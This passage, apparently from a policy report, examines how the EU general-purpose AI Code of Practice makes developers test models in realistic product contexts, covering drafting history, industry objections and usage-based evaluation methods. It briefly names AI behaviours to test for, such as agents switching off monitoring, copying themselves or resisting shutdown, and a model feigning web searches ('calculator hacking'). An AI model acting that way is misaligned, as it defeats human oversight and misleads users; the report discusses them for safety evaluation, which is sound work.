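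The last condition puts the burden on the provider, because a known integration counts unless the provider can exclude a similar use. A provider whose model handles only text could exclude a product that steers delivery robots from live video. A ban in the terms of service is a much weaker reason to exclude a use, since people break such terms, and the Code lists breaches of use restrictions among the things to monitor after release. A provider that publishes its model's parameters can exclude very few uses. The Code does not define how certain the provider must be. If excluding a use required complete certainty, almost every known use would count, so a standard of reasonable confidence fits the principle of proportionality better.

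### Testing for people who misuse the model

Under point (1), Signatories have to elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the misuse actors in their risk scenarios could. If a scenario involves criminals who can fine-tune a model and write their own scaffolding, the provider has to use comparable skill in its tests. The appendix does not describe the misuse actors. The glossary defines one group of attackers, roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but that definition is for protecting the developer's own systems. A Signatory could use it for its cyber tests, though it would make little sense for a scenario about an untrained person in a laboratory.

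An evaluation that matches misuse actors still needs to match the expected use context, and vice versa. A skilled attacker may get more out of a model than any ordinary product does, but may lack the product's access to a company's records or its millions of conversations with customers. Loss of control, one of the risks that every Signatory has to assess, can occur without a malicious person. If an agent escapes human control while doing its assigned work, there may be no misuse actor to match, so a realistic test should be based mostly on the expected use context.

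Appendix 3.3 of the Code also commits Signatories to test how well their safeguards hold up, including under attack. The more the release decision depends on the safeguards, the more thorough the testing must be. A separate requirement gives evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. A Signatory that followed both requirements could report how dangerous the model is by itself and how much of that danger remains in the public product. If the Signatory also gave vetted users a more permissive version, it would need to run a further test with the looser safeguards. GovAI found that biological risk evaluations covered such programmes less consistently than ordinary public releases.

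### From a test result to a release decision

These detailed requirements apply before a Signatory places a model on the market, and again when certain changes occur. During development, the Signatory may use lighter tests that do not have to follow Appendix 3. A company could therefore use an unreleased model in its own research for months before it had to run a full evaluation that matches that use.

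Tests based on known products cannot uncover a use that nobody has thought of, so Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and the limits of a model's abilities. The Code sets no minimum for this testing. For evaluations in general, it describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

Appendix 3.1 adds that evaluations must have external validity, which the glossary defines as being "suitably calibrated" for the results to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. This is harder to achieve than providing the right tools, since a model may still be able to distinguish a well-equipped test from real use. The suggested evidence is modest, however. A provider may document the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. For SWE-bench Verified, such a document would have recorded that the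 automated tests leave out a project's maintainers, but not how much this mattered. METR learned that only by asking real maintainers. The list of suggested evidence is not exhaustive, but no provision clearly obliges a Signatory to compare test results with real-world judgements in this way.

Signatories must account for the remaining uncertainty when they decide whether to release a model. Under Measure 4.1, they define risk tiers by measurable capabilities and decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that underestimate the model's capabilities, later improvements in those capabilities, and safeguards that people get around. The Code does not specify how large the margin must be.

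### Reporting, monitoring and updates

A Signatory describes its assessment in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. Measure 7.1(2) requires the report to describe how people have used the model and how the Signatory expects them to use it, including to develop or oversee other models. Measure 7.3(1)(b) requires it to explain the uncertainties and assumptions about use and integration. These requirements make it harder to define the expected use context too narrowly, because an official can compare the reported uses with the test contexts. For example, the official can ask why a Signatory tested only short questions if it expects customers to run long, unsupervised jobs.

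The report must also include the system prompt, but one model may be used with many different prompts. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* argues from the purpose of the provision that a Signatory has to supply the prompts for all its own AI systems that use the model. It often will not have the prompts for other companies' systems. Measure 10.1(2) allows for this, because it requires the Signatory to keep a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems only as far as the Signatory is aware of it.

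Measure 3.5 requires appropriate monitoring after release. If a Signatory offers its own products built on the model, it must monitor the model in them. It must also consider methods that can reveal what happens in other companies' products, such as user feedback, incident reports, public forums and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. In July 2026, the AI Office told Signatories that analysing real use can complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

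The Code does more to inform downstream providers, the companies that build on a model, than to inform the model's developer about what they build. The Transparency chapter, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), requires Signatories to give downstream providers documentation. Signatories also normally have 14 days to answer requests for further information that these providers need. Downstream providers do not promise in return to tell the developer what they are building. The Safety and Security chapter recommends cooperation and mentions information-sharing agreements, so a Signatory may have to get these details through its contracts.

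Measure 7.6 connects monitoring with new tests by requiring a Signatory to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Examples of such grounds include material changes in how people use or integrate the model, access to more tools, a larger computing budget, serious incidents or near misses involving this model or a similar one, and developments that undermine the external validity of earlier tests. A new product requires an update only if it casts serious doubt on the earlier conclusion that the risk was acceptable.

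When an update is due, the Signatory repeats the full assessment, except for parts that are still appropriate. If the Signatory made the update necessary by deliberately changing the model, it must finish this work before releasing the change. Otherwise it must finish within a "reasonable" time. Its most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, including when the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. This exception does not mention use, so a model that stays the same while customers find new purposes for it may not need the regular update. The Signatory would then have to notice the change in use through monitoring.

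Appendix 2 reduces some of these duties for "similarly safe or safer" models. To qualify for a given risk, a model must score no higher than a safe reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The Signatory must also not foresee any materially different risk scenario or know of any difference, such as new affordances, that could be expected to increase the risk materially. The Signatory then does not need independent external evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the six-monthly update is not required either. The Code does not list Appendix 3.2 among the exemptions. Here a general test partly replaces specific ones, but the condition about affordances prevents a provider from relying on benchmark scores alone when a model gets powerful new tools.

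### A coding agent and a customer-service agent

Suppose a Signatory sells access to its model over the internet and plans to release a coding agent with shell access, which lets the model run commands on a computer. The company also knows that customer-service agents run on rivals' models. The coding agent counts as an expected use because the company plans to release it. Customer service also counts if the rivals' models are similar, because the company knows about these agents and any of its customers could build one. This is true even if the company has no interest in the customer-service market.

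The four risks in the table are the ones that every Signatory has to assess. The Code does not prescribe the tests, but a defensible set might look like this:

| Risk | In the coding agent | In a customer-service agent | With a misuse actor's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale cyberattacks | Finding and using security flaws over long runs with a shell | Taking other people's data through the agent's access to records | Attack tasks with fine-tuning and custom scaffolding |
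| Loss of control | Switching off monitoring, copying itself or resisting shutdown | Evading limits on what it may do without approval | Often no misuse actor to match |
| Harmful manipulation | Probably a low priority | Covertly changing beliefs in long, personalised conversations | A campaign aimed at a large population |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | Running scientific software for a dangerous project | Probably a low priority | Help for the kinds of people in the risk scenarios |

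To test the model as a coding agent, the company needs a working computer environment, scaffolding as capable as the planned product's and a comparable computing budget. For customer service, it could build one test agent with typical tools, such as those for reading customer records and sending messages, without copying each rival's product. It also needs open-ended tests, tests of its safeguards and, unless an exception applies, independent external evaluators. If the model's predecessor had no shell access, the company could not avoid using external evaluators for cyber risk merely by showing that the new model scores no higher than the predecessor on benchmarks.

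Suppose the company's next cyber risk tier begins at 50% success on a set of attack tasks. The model completes 20% of them without tools, 34% in the coding agent's environment and 41% with a capable attacker's methods. Better scaffolding added 6 points to the previous model's score within six months of its release. With the same gain, a company that had tested only without tools would expect 26% and see little reason for concern, but the 41% result implies 47%, just below the tier. If that result comes from 200 independent attempts, its 95% margin of error is about 7 points (1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 / 200)), so the later score could be as high as 54%.

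One company might proceed based on the 47%, while another might treat the model as already in the tier and apply the stronger safeguards its framework requires for that tier. The Code requires each company to justify its safety margin but provides no formula for choosing between the two approaches.

In the Model Report, the company describes both kinds of agent as expected uses and explains what it does not know, such as how many customers will let the coding agent run commands without approval. It gives the results, explains how it elicited the model's capabilities, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also has to name foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would fail, which might include use of the coding agent on power station control systems.

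If monitoring later shows customers doing that, the company has to reassess the risk and update the report. A near miss involving a rival's customer-service agent could also require this, because it concerns a similar model. If giving its own coding agent a web browser and ten times the computing budget would undermine the company's case for release, it has to finish the new assessment before making the change. Redesigning a menu would not require a new assessment or an updated report.

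### What the duty leaves out

None of this requires the company to test whether its coding agent writes good software or whether a customer-service agent pays the right refunds. A wrong refund harms a customer but is not a systemic risk, and neither are most of the other failures that matter to a buyer, such as slow answers, cluttered charts and code that a maintainer would reject.

The line between poor quality and systemic risk is less clear when many people depend on one model. The Code lists unreliable performance and use for unsuitable purposes among possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories also have to consider risks to public health and non-discrimination when they identify systemic risks. If one model triaged callers for thousands of clinics and misjudged heart attacks in the same way everywhere, its developer could not dismiss this as only poor quality. But to count as systemic,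 the risk would have to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is doubtful if an older model would make the same mistake.

Even if the risk qualified, the developer would have to assess it across all those clinics, but would not have to certify the triage tool for any one of them. A hospital would still need evidence about its own callers, nurses and guidelines, which the Code does not commit the model's developer to provide.

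## Should a model's developer have to test for other companies' products?

An earlier draft of the Code would have required some of these customers to run tests as well. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) had a separate measure, 10.5, called "Models as part of systems". It would have required a developer that planned to build its model into its own product to test the model with the same kind of scaffolding or tools, where relevant to the risk. The developer would also have had to repeat some or all of the tests if the conditions of use later changed in a major way.

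A developer with no product of its own, such as one that only licensed its model to businesses, would have had to enforce licence terms requiring each licensee to test the model in a system representative of the one it planned to use. Each licensee would have had to match the developer's standard of rigour, with some allowance for the licensee's resources.

The licensing rule oddly applied only to developers that did not use the model in any system themselves. A company that ran its own chatbot and also sold access to thousands of businesses would have been exempt, and several of the largest developers do both. Companies that only released their models openly would have been covered, although they can do little in practice to enforce a licence against people who download a model anonymously.

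Another measure, 10.12, partly filled this gap. If other monitoring of a model did not produce enough information, the developer would have enforced licences requiring customers to share key evidence about systemic risks. The draft proposed that half of all licensees should report useful evidence about the highest tiers of risk, as a target.

### How the duty moved from customers to developers

The drafters received 336 survey responses to this text, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The third draft came out on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Its Measure II.4.7 kept the rules about a developer's own products but no longer required licensees to run tests. Instead, the developer's evaluations had to take into account "reasonably foreseeable integrations" of the model, as appropriate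 to the risk. A developer with no product of its own and too little information about its customers' systems had to use best efforts to get that information from them.

The drafters said the main change was that "information collection through licensing" was no longer mandatory. This understates the change, since Measure 10.5 had required licensees to carry out tests as well as pass on information. Under the new version, developers no longer had to police their customers, but their own tests had to reflect a wider range of products.

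The final text no longer has a separate measure on models as parts of systems, but it includes most of that measure's elements elsewhere, some in a weaker form.

| Element | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own products | Test with the same kind of scaffolding or tools | Same | Match the expected use context, including planned or considered integrations |
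| Other companies' products | Some licensees test a representative system | The developer considers reasonably foreseeable integrations | The developer considers known integrations of similar models, unless it can exclude such uses |
| Information from customers | Licences require it if other methods fall short | Best efforts to cooperate if other methods fall short | A recital recognises the importance of cooperation, which may involve agreements |
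| Changes after release | Re-evaluate after a major change | Reassess after a material change, as necessary | Reassess if a change undermines the case for accepting the risk |

The phrase "expected use context" came from a different measure, which had similar wording in the second and third drafts but was mainly about languages and types of input, such as whether evaluators had tested a multilingual model only in English. The final text moved the phrase into the appendix on elicitation and gave scaffolding and tools as its examples. This made it the main rule on testing a model as part of a product.

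In the final text, Samwald and colleagues instead list changing a licence as one way to restrict a model whose risks are unacceptable. A developer could change its licence to stop a customer from connecting the model to certain equipment, but the Code does not require the developer to make the customer test anything.

It is unclear how far lobbying caused these changes. The drafters said they wanted to give developers flexible ways to collect information. They were also under pressure, since several large developers had said they would not sign the previous version, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. That threat concerned the whole Code, so it is weak evidence that lobbying changed any single measure.

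### Microsoft's objections

Microsoft objected to both drafts in papers that it sent to Germany's economics ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025. The German parliament's public lobbying register identifies the company as the sender. The entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), lists among Microsoft's aims a sensible division of responsibility between model providers, AI system providers and the companies that use those systems. Microsoft had an interest on both sides because it develops models and also builds products on other companies' models.

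The February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (Microsoft, 2025), asked the drafters to limit the Code to what companies can do "exclusively at the model layer". It argued that the Act's rules for high-risk systems already cover risks that arise in products. It therefore recommended that the Code explain how model and system assessments work together, and drop the provisions on evaluating a model for "all existing and future system-level deployment scenarios" relevant to a risk.

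That description exaggerated what the second draft required. Measure 10.5 began with a broad commitment to assess models as parts of systems, but its specific duties covered the systems that a developer or its licensee planned to use. Microsoft's fear was more reasonable for the third draft, because a general-purpose model has very many reasonably foreseeable integrations.

In April, Microsoft argued in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (Microsoft, 2025) that the Code should not oblige developers to "conduct, mandate, or report on system-level evaluations", and that they should treat a product's context as an optional indicator. Microsoft proposed deleting Measure II.11.1 to achieve this, but probably meant II.4.7, because II.11.1 was about outside assessors, as the paper correctly notes elsewhere.

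The argument about duplication has some merit. The Act's high-risk rules cover systems used in listed fields such as hiring, education and emergency triage, so the builder of a hospital's triage tool would probably have to comply with them. Requiring the model's developer to test the finished tool too could waste effort and leave it unclear who should fix a fault.

But a general coding agent normally falls outside the listed fields, even if it can break into other companies' networks. The high-risk rules therefore leave a gap where some of the most serious systemic risks could arise. Under the Act, a company that builds its own model into its own system has to follow the rules for both models and systems, according to the law firm AKD's guide, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

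Microsoft's claim that the drafts went beyond the Act is harder to defend. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from the use of a model, and people mostly use models through products. A developer that ignored every product would overlook most of the ways those risks could arise.

The disagreement is clearest over harmful manipulation. Microsoft argued that manipulative behaviour usually comes from features that companies add when they build a product, so it is especially hard to measure in the model alone. It wanted to remove manipulation from the core list of risks, and pointed out that the Act already prohibits certain manipulative systems. The final Code kept manipulation on the list. If Microsoft is right about where manipulation comes from, that is also a reason to test the model in long conversations with memory and personal data.

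Microsoft also wanted to limit monitoring after release. In February it argued that monitoring customers' systems can threaten privacy and conflict with rules for customers in highly regulated industries. It proposed requiring developers only to receive, investigate and act on reports from the companies that build and use the systems. This would protect a bank's confidential records, for example, but the developer would learn only about problems the bank noticed and chose to report.

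### Responses from other groups

Hugging Face took a more favorable view of the provision on systems. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) called the third draft's guidance on models as parts of systems "helpful", and welcomed the draft's allowances for small companies and the supporting role for the AI Office. Hugging Face's model-sharing platform hosts many models from small developers, so its support suggests that the softer wording had met at least some of the practical concerns.

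Hugging Face objected that the third draft limited some details to the authorities, including the results of specific evaluations and the steps taken to deal with personal or prohibited data. It argued that downstream providers need these details to work out where they can safely use a model and what further tests to run. Handing responsibility to the builder of a product makes little sense if the builder cannot find out what the developer has already tested.

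The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, defended regulating the models themselves. Its director, Gaia Marcus, compared a general-purpose model to a car engine. She argued that regulators set safety standards for the engine instead of certifying each vehicle built with it, and that the Code does something similar for the models inside thousands of applications.

The comparison explains why it is efficient to test a shared component once. However, EU authorities also approve each type of car, because a sound engine does not guarantee good brakes. An engine also gains no new abilities in a different car, whereas a model can do much more once somebody connects it to a command line. The comparison therefore supports testing the model thoroughly, but not only in isolation.

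### Who is able to run the tests?

The practical argument for giving developers the duty is that most of their customers could not carry it out. The third draft lists what an evaluation team may need, including being able to fine-tune the model, see its reasoning and use a version without safeguards. A company that buys access over the internet usually has few of these. Under the draft, several team members should also have a relevant doctorate, a published evaluation, three years of applied experience or similar credentials. A retailer that uses an AI customer-service agent is unlikely to employ such a team.

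The second draft tried to solve this by letting developers give licensees scientific information and tools for testing. The third draft required larger developers to share their tools and best practices with others, including downstream providers. Sharing tools would help companies that lack the skill to test, but a developer would have good reason not to give hundreds of customers a version of its model without safeguards.

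Requiring every customer to test its own product would also repeat a lot of work. If 500 companies built products on one model and each spent the suggested 20 business days on a single risk, they would spend 10,000 business days, much of it measuring the same abilities. If the products fell into ten groups with similar abilities, the developer could test one typical product from each group in 200 business days. But it would miss any danger specific to one of the 490 products it did not test.

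Testing the model only by itself would be cheaper still, but it would miss some dangers. For example, teams of agents built a much worse program for treating sepsis than single agents running on the same model did. A developer that sells a model for use in teams can find this kind of problem once and warn all its customers. Many customers would probably miss it if each had to find it separately.

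### Who knows how people will use the product?

The best argument against requiring developers to test for other companies' products is that they often lack the facts that make a use dangerous. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that most safety questions can't be answered without context. Its main example is a phishing email, which may only mention a deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write all such emails would have to refuse ordinary ones too.

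They make the same argument about disinformation. Even a model that never wrote anything false could summarise true news stories for a campaigner, who could then add misleading context. A test that counted false statements would miss this use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased reluctance to get vaccinated about 50 times as much as false content did.

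Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They accept that it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce content that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. They also think it is reasonable to study a model by itself to see how often it gives wrong answers to people who rely on it. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements for either side are unhelpful.

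The essay's recommendations don't support Microsoft's proposals to make context optional in the tests and to loosen the monitoring, although the essay might seem to favor the company. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to give early warning of what attackers could do with the best models, which may require building better attack tools. Such testing is closer to the tests with realistic scaffolding that the Code requires than to a test of the bare model. They also propose requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. A host can examine hundreds of requests from one account, whereas the model usually has to judge a single request.

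In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that third parties should lead this kind of testing, because developers have an incentive not to look for dangers. A developer that builds a very effective hacking tool around its model may learn that the model is dangerous but have no way to prevent the misuse. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a dangerous model. The final Code partly addresses this problem by requiring independent external evaluators in many cases. Microsoft had asked the drafters to make outside assessment voluntary, arguing that there were few expert assessors and no settled way to judge their tests.

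### Rules for uses, models or the whole chain

Wang and colleagues, one of whom works at Microsoft Research, prefer rules for particular uses because rules based on a technical feature can cover harmless products, miss dangerous ones and encourage companies to evade them. They give the example of the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which applied to plants altered with one kind of DNA technology. Seed producers turned to causing random mutations with radiation and chemicals, a method that may be as risky or riskier. A Code that required tests only of bare models could create a similar loophole, since a company could give a model a dangerous ability through scaffolding that nobody had to test.

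Wang and colleagues would allow rules based on technical features only when rules for uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits exceed its harms. They discuss biological weapons and loss of control as cases where waiting for the harm to appear could be disastrous. The Code covers both, so its duties for developers fit the exception fairly well for those risks. The fit is less clear for harmful manipulation, which depends more on the product and is harder to attribute to the model.

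Their third recommendation is to look beyond AI companies to the whole "risk chain", the series of steps that leads from an intention to harm being done. For a biological weapon, the steps include getting an idea, turning it into genetic data, making a live organism, and growing, testing and releasing it. Regulators would first identify what makes each step difficult, such as the need for expertise or materials. They would then check how AI might remove those difficulties and which existing laws depend on them.

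Screening by suppliers can matter more than whether the developer or the customer tests the model, as a simplified example with three steps shows. If an attacker has a 50% chance of designing the organism, a 20% chance of making it and a 5% chance of releasing it effectively, the attack succeeds 0.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05). A model that raises the first chance to 100% and the second to 40% increases the total to 2%. If suppliers then halved the second chance by screening orders for dangerous materials, the total would fall to 1% without the suppliers having to test the model.

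But regulators can estimate how a model changes each step only if somebody has tested the model with the tools an attacker would use. Regulating the whole chain gives them more places to intervene, though they still need those tests.

Wang and colleagues also explain why it is hard to blame a developer for what happens in a customer's product. The developer may not be able to foresee the use, and courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes planned by phone. Under a rule of American product liability, the maker of a component is liable only if the component is defective, the integration makes it defective, or the maker takes a substantial part in the integration. To apply this rule, a court must be able to tell the component from the finished product. Once a customer has fine-tuned a model, it may be very difficult to determine whose work caused a failure.

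They do not conclude that developers should be exempt. A few companies control the main models, keep access to their core components and have great power over the businesses that depend on them. These companies can also change a model for all their customers at once, which no single customer can do.

### The compromise in the final text

The final Code is closer to the supporters of wider duties on what a developer's tests must include, but closer to Microsoft on who must test a finished product. One recital contains both positions, saying that the chapter applies to providers of models "and not AI systems" but that these providers should consider the foreseeable system around the model.

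A developer that has to test its model for use in customer-service agents does not have to test a particular airline's agent or make the airline do so. The developer's duty is broader than in the second draft because a developer with its own chatbot also has to consider what other companies build, but it is narrower because no customer has to run a test to satisfy the Code.

This division is sensible for dangers that many products share, since the developer can find them more cheaply than its customers can. It works less well for a danger that comes from one customer's unusual tools or data. If the airline's agent is not a high-risk system, neither the Code nor the Act's high-risk rules require anybody to test that combination of model, tools and data before passengers use it.

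A customer that changes the model itself may be in a different position. The drafters of the third version noted that such a company could take on a model provider's duties, but thought these should cover only its own modification. That limit is hard to apply to fine-tuning, which can change a model's behavior on subjects outside the training data. In the experiment that trained GPT-4o on insecure code, the model also gave hostile answers on other subjects, which tests of its coding alone would have missed.

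## How are evaluations built to resemble real use?

Whether a developer or a customer runs the tests, somebody has to build them. A company that wanted to test the office assistant from the earlier example could do so in seven steps:

1. Find out what people do with the assistant, or with the product it will replace, from usage records, surveys or interviews.
2. Group the uses into kinds, such as answering a complaint or summarising a contract. Each kind should be narrow enough for a single score to be meaningful.
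3. Choose cases from each kind, most of them at random and some because a failure would be serious.
4. Rebuild the working conditions: the system prompt, the files and programs the assistant can open, and the usual limits on time and cost.
5. Define success from the customer's side. A good answer to a complaint might have to state the refund rules correctly and need less than a minute of editing.
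6. Grade the results, with people checking at least a sample of any automatic grades.
7. Weight each kind of use by its share of real use, using the reweighting formula, and publish the separate scores too.

The company cannot correct an early mistake in a later step. If it never learns that a fifth of its customers use the assistant for translation, it cannot find out how well the assistant translates by grading more carefully.

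### Finding out what people do

Developers hold records of millions of conversations, but employees who read them would see medical worries and business secrets. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how Anthropic instead has a model read each conversation and write a short summary of it, such as what the user wanted done. Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and a standard algorithm sorts the embeddings into clusters. A model then names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy, which analysts can study without seeing the conversations.

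To check the method, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each, so this step is cheap for a developer with its own records.

Clio protects privacy in four steps. The model leaves private details out of each summary, the system drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, the model leaves private details out of each cluster description, and a final check removes any cluster that still contains private details. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters. But Tamkin and colleagues offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because Clio's output is free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from such summaries,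 which is a harder test than an audit for accidental leaks.

OpenAI sorts messages into a fixed list of categories. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) drew one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Software removed personal details, and language models then classified the messages without any researcher reading them. A fixed list makes months easy to compare, but a new kind of use falls under "other" until somebody adds a category. Clio's clusters can reveal unexpected uses but are harder to compare over time.

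For its later monthly statistics, which use samples of 100,000 messages, OpenAI also adds random noise to the counts. This gives a guarantee known as differential privacy:

P(result with the message) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the message) + δ

OpenAI sets ε to 2. Since e² is about 7.4, including any one message can make a published result at most about 7.4 times as likely, plus a tiny allowance, δ. The guarantee applies to single messages, so a person who mentioned the same secret in 50 messages has weaker protection.

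Both companies have published newer figures. Anthropic (2026) analysed conversations from one week in February for the March edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day and classified what each one produced. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) updates the ChatGPT figures to the second quarter of 2026.

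| Product and period | Unit | Some of the main shares |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans, to mid-2025 | Messages | Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing: nearly 80% together; programming: 4.2%; outside work: 73% in June 2025 |
| ChatGPT, personal plans, second quarter of 2026 | Messages | Making, analysing or finding images and other media: 7.8% |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | Conversations | Computing and mathematical tasks: 35%; personal use: 42%; coursework: 12% |
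| Claude chat and Cowork (an agent for office work), spring 2026 | Conversations | Explanations: 17%; documents and reports: 15%; guidance: 11% |

A benchmark weighted to match how people use Claude would give coding far too much weight for ChatGPT users, partly because the two companies have different customers and partly because they count usage in different units. If someone has one 40-message conversation about coding and ten single-message conversations about recipes, coding makes up 9% of their conversations but 80% of their messages. Evaluators have to choose the unit that suits their purpose, and neither unit measures how much harm a mistake would do.

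The mix of uses also depends on when the data is collected. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Personal use rises from about 35% of Claude chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to almost half at weekends. Requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A developer that weighted its evaluation by usage in the February week would have given tax too little weight just before people needed help with it.

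Most of these studies leave out business customers. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers use up to September, excludes company accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents business and technical uses. Those are also the uses where agents are likely to have access to company records and code.

People can work with a model differently in different products, even on the same task. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median session that produces one has one human prompt. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the difference in autonomy between the two settings to people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest to a different mix of outputs. A test of article writing for Claude Code should therefore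 give the model one instruction and let it finish, while a test for the chat product needs someone to reply to the model.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has a product can take test cases from it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took a random sample of conversations with an existing ChatGPT model and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the new model is in use, the same grader checks real conversations, and its results are compared with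 the forecast.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 forecasts for three of the models, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The researchers compared the method with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying ordinary conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, while the challenging prompts did so in 7, about as many as guessing would.

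Challenging prompts are still useful for finding faults. OpenAI also looks for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and found that these were about twice as likely to contain a violation of its rules for model behaviour. But a sample chosen because something went wrong cannot show how often a model fails in general use, and it may miss prompts that the old model handled well but a new one does not.

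For GPT-5.4, replay predicted the rates of 11 of the 20 faults more accurately than a much simpler forecast that each fault would stay as common as before. It was no more accurate overall, mainly because many rates had hardly changed since GPT-5.2. Replay was more useful for the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with the smaller error for 8 of them. A developer cannot know before release which rates will change, so it would still have reason to run the test.

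The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of the large errors to differences between the test software and the real product, such as how the tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In this study, rebuilding the conditions (step 4) was a bigger problem than choosing representative conversations (step 3).

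Replaying conversations mostly takes computing power, which OpenAI sees as an advantage because a developer can cover more situations by replaying more conversations instead of writing more tests by hand. Like any test of limited size, this method can still miss very rare faults.

The main weakness is that only the developer has the records. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI had expected these conversations to be a poorer guide because people may not have shared sensitive ones and habits have changed since. An outside evaluator can still get a rough picture this way, at least for chat, but WildChat contains little that resembles a modern agent's work.

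### Sampling tasks from occupations

Usage records contain little information about work that people have not yet given to a model. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) instead used economic data. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and selected the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each. Professionals in these 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. A task takes a professional seven hours on average.

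Experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with that of human professionals without being told which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of the tasks in a subset of 220. Some experts may have guessed which work came from a model, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Also in October 2025, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was only 2.5%. Both tests use real work and compare the results with a professional's product, so that kind of realism does not determine the score. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects include architecture and video, while GDPval's tasks mostly involve producing documents from complete instructions. Anyone citing either score as the share of "real work" that AI can do would have to explain why that test's tasks are the right ones. Both scores are also more than a year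 old, and models have improved greatly since then.

Expert grading is expensive because each comparison took over an hour, and the team collected nine per task for each model. If experts made every comparison separately, testing one model on 220 tasks would require 1,980 comparisons and take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. An automatic grader is much cheaper and agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. But a small gap in average agreement can still hide a consistent bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues warn in *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) that a model used as a judge may add little independent evidence if it shares the preferences or blind spots of the model it grades.

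GDPval's main weakness is that each request contains everything the model needs to know. At work, people often have to find out what the client wants, who has the right file and which unwritten rules apply. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they received less of this context. The benchmark also excludes work that depends on talking to other people or using a company's own software. Because it has the same number of tasks for every occupation, its average score does not reflect the mix of tasks people use any product for. It also leaves out most of what people do on ChatGPT's personal plans, where nearly three quarters of messages had nothing to do with work in mid-2025.

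### Simulated users, real participants and field tests

A user may misunderstand an answer, correct the model or give up. Evaluators cannot observe this when they replay a conversation to get a single reply, or when the model completes a task alone.

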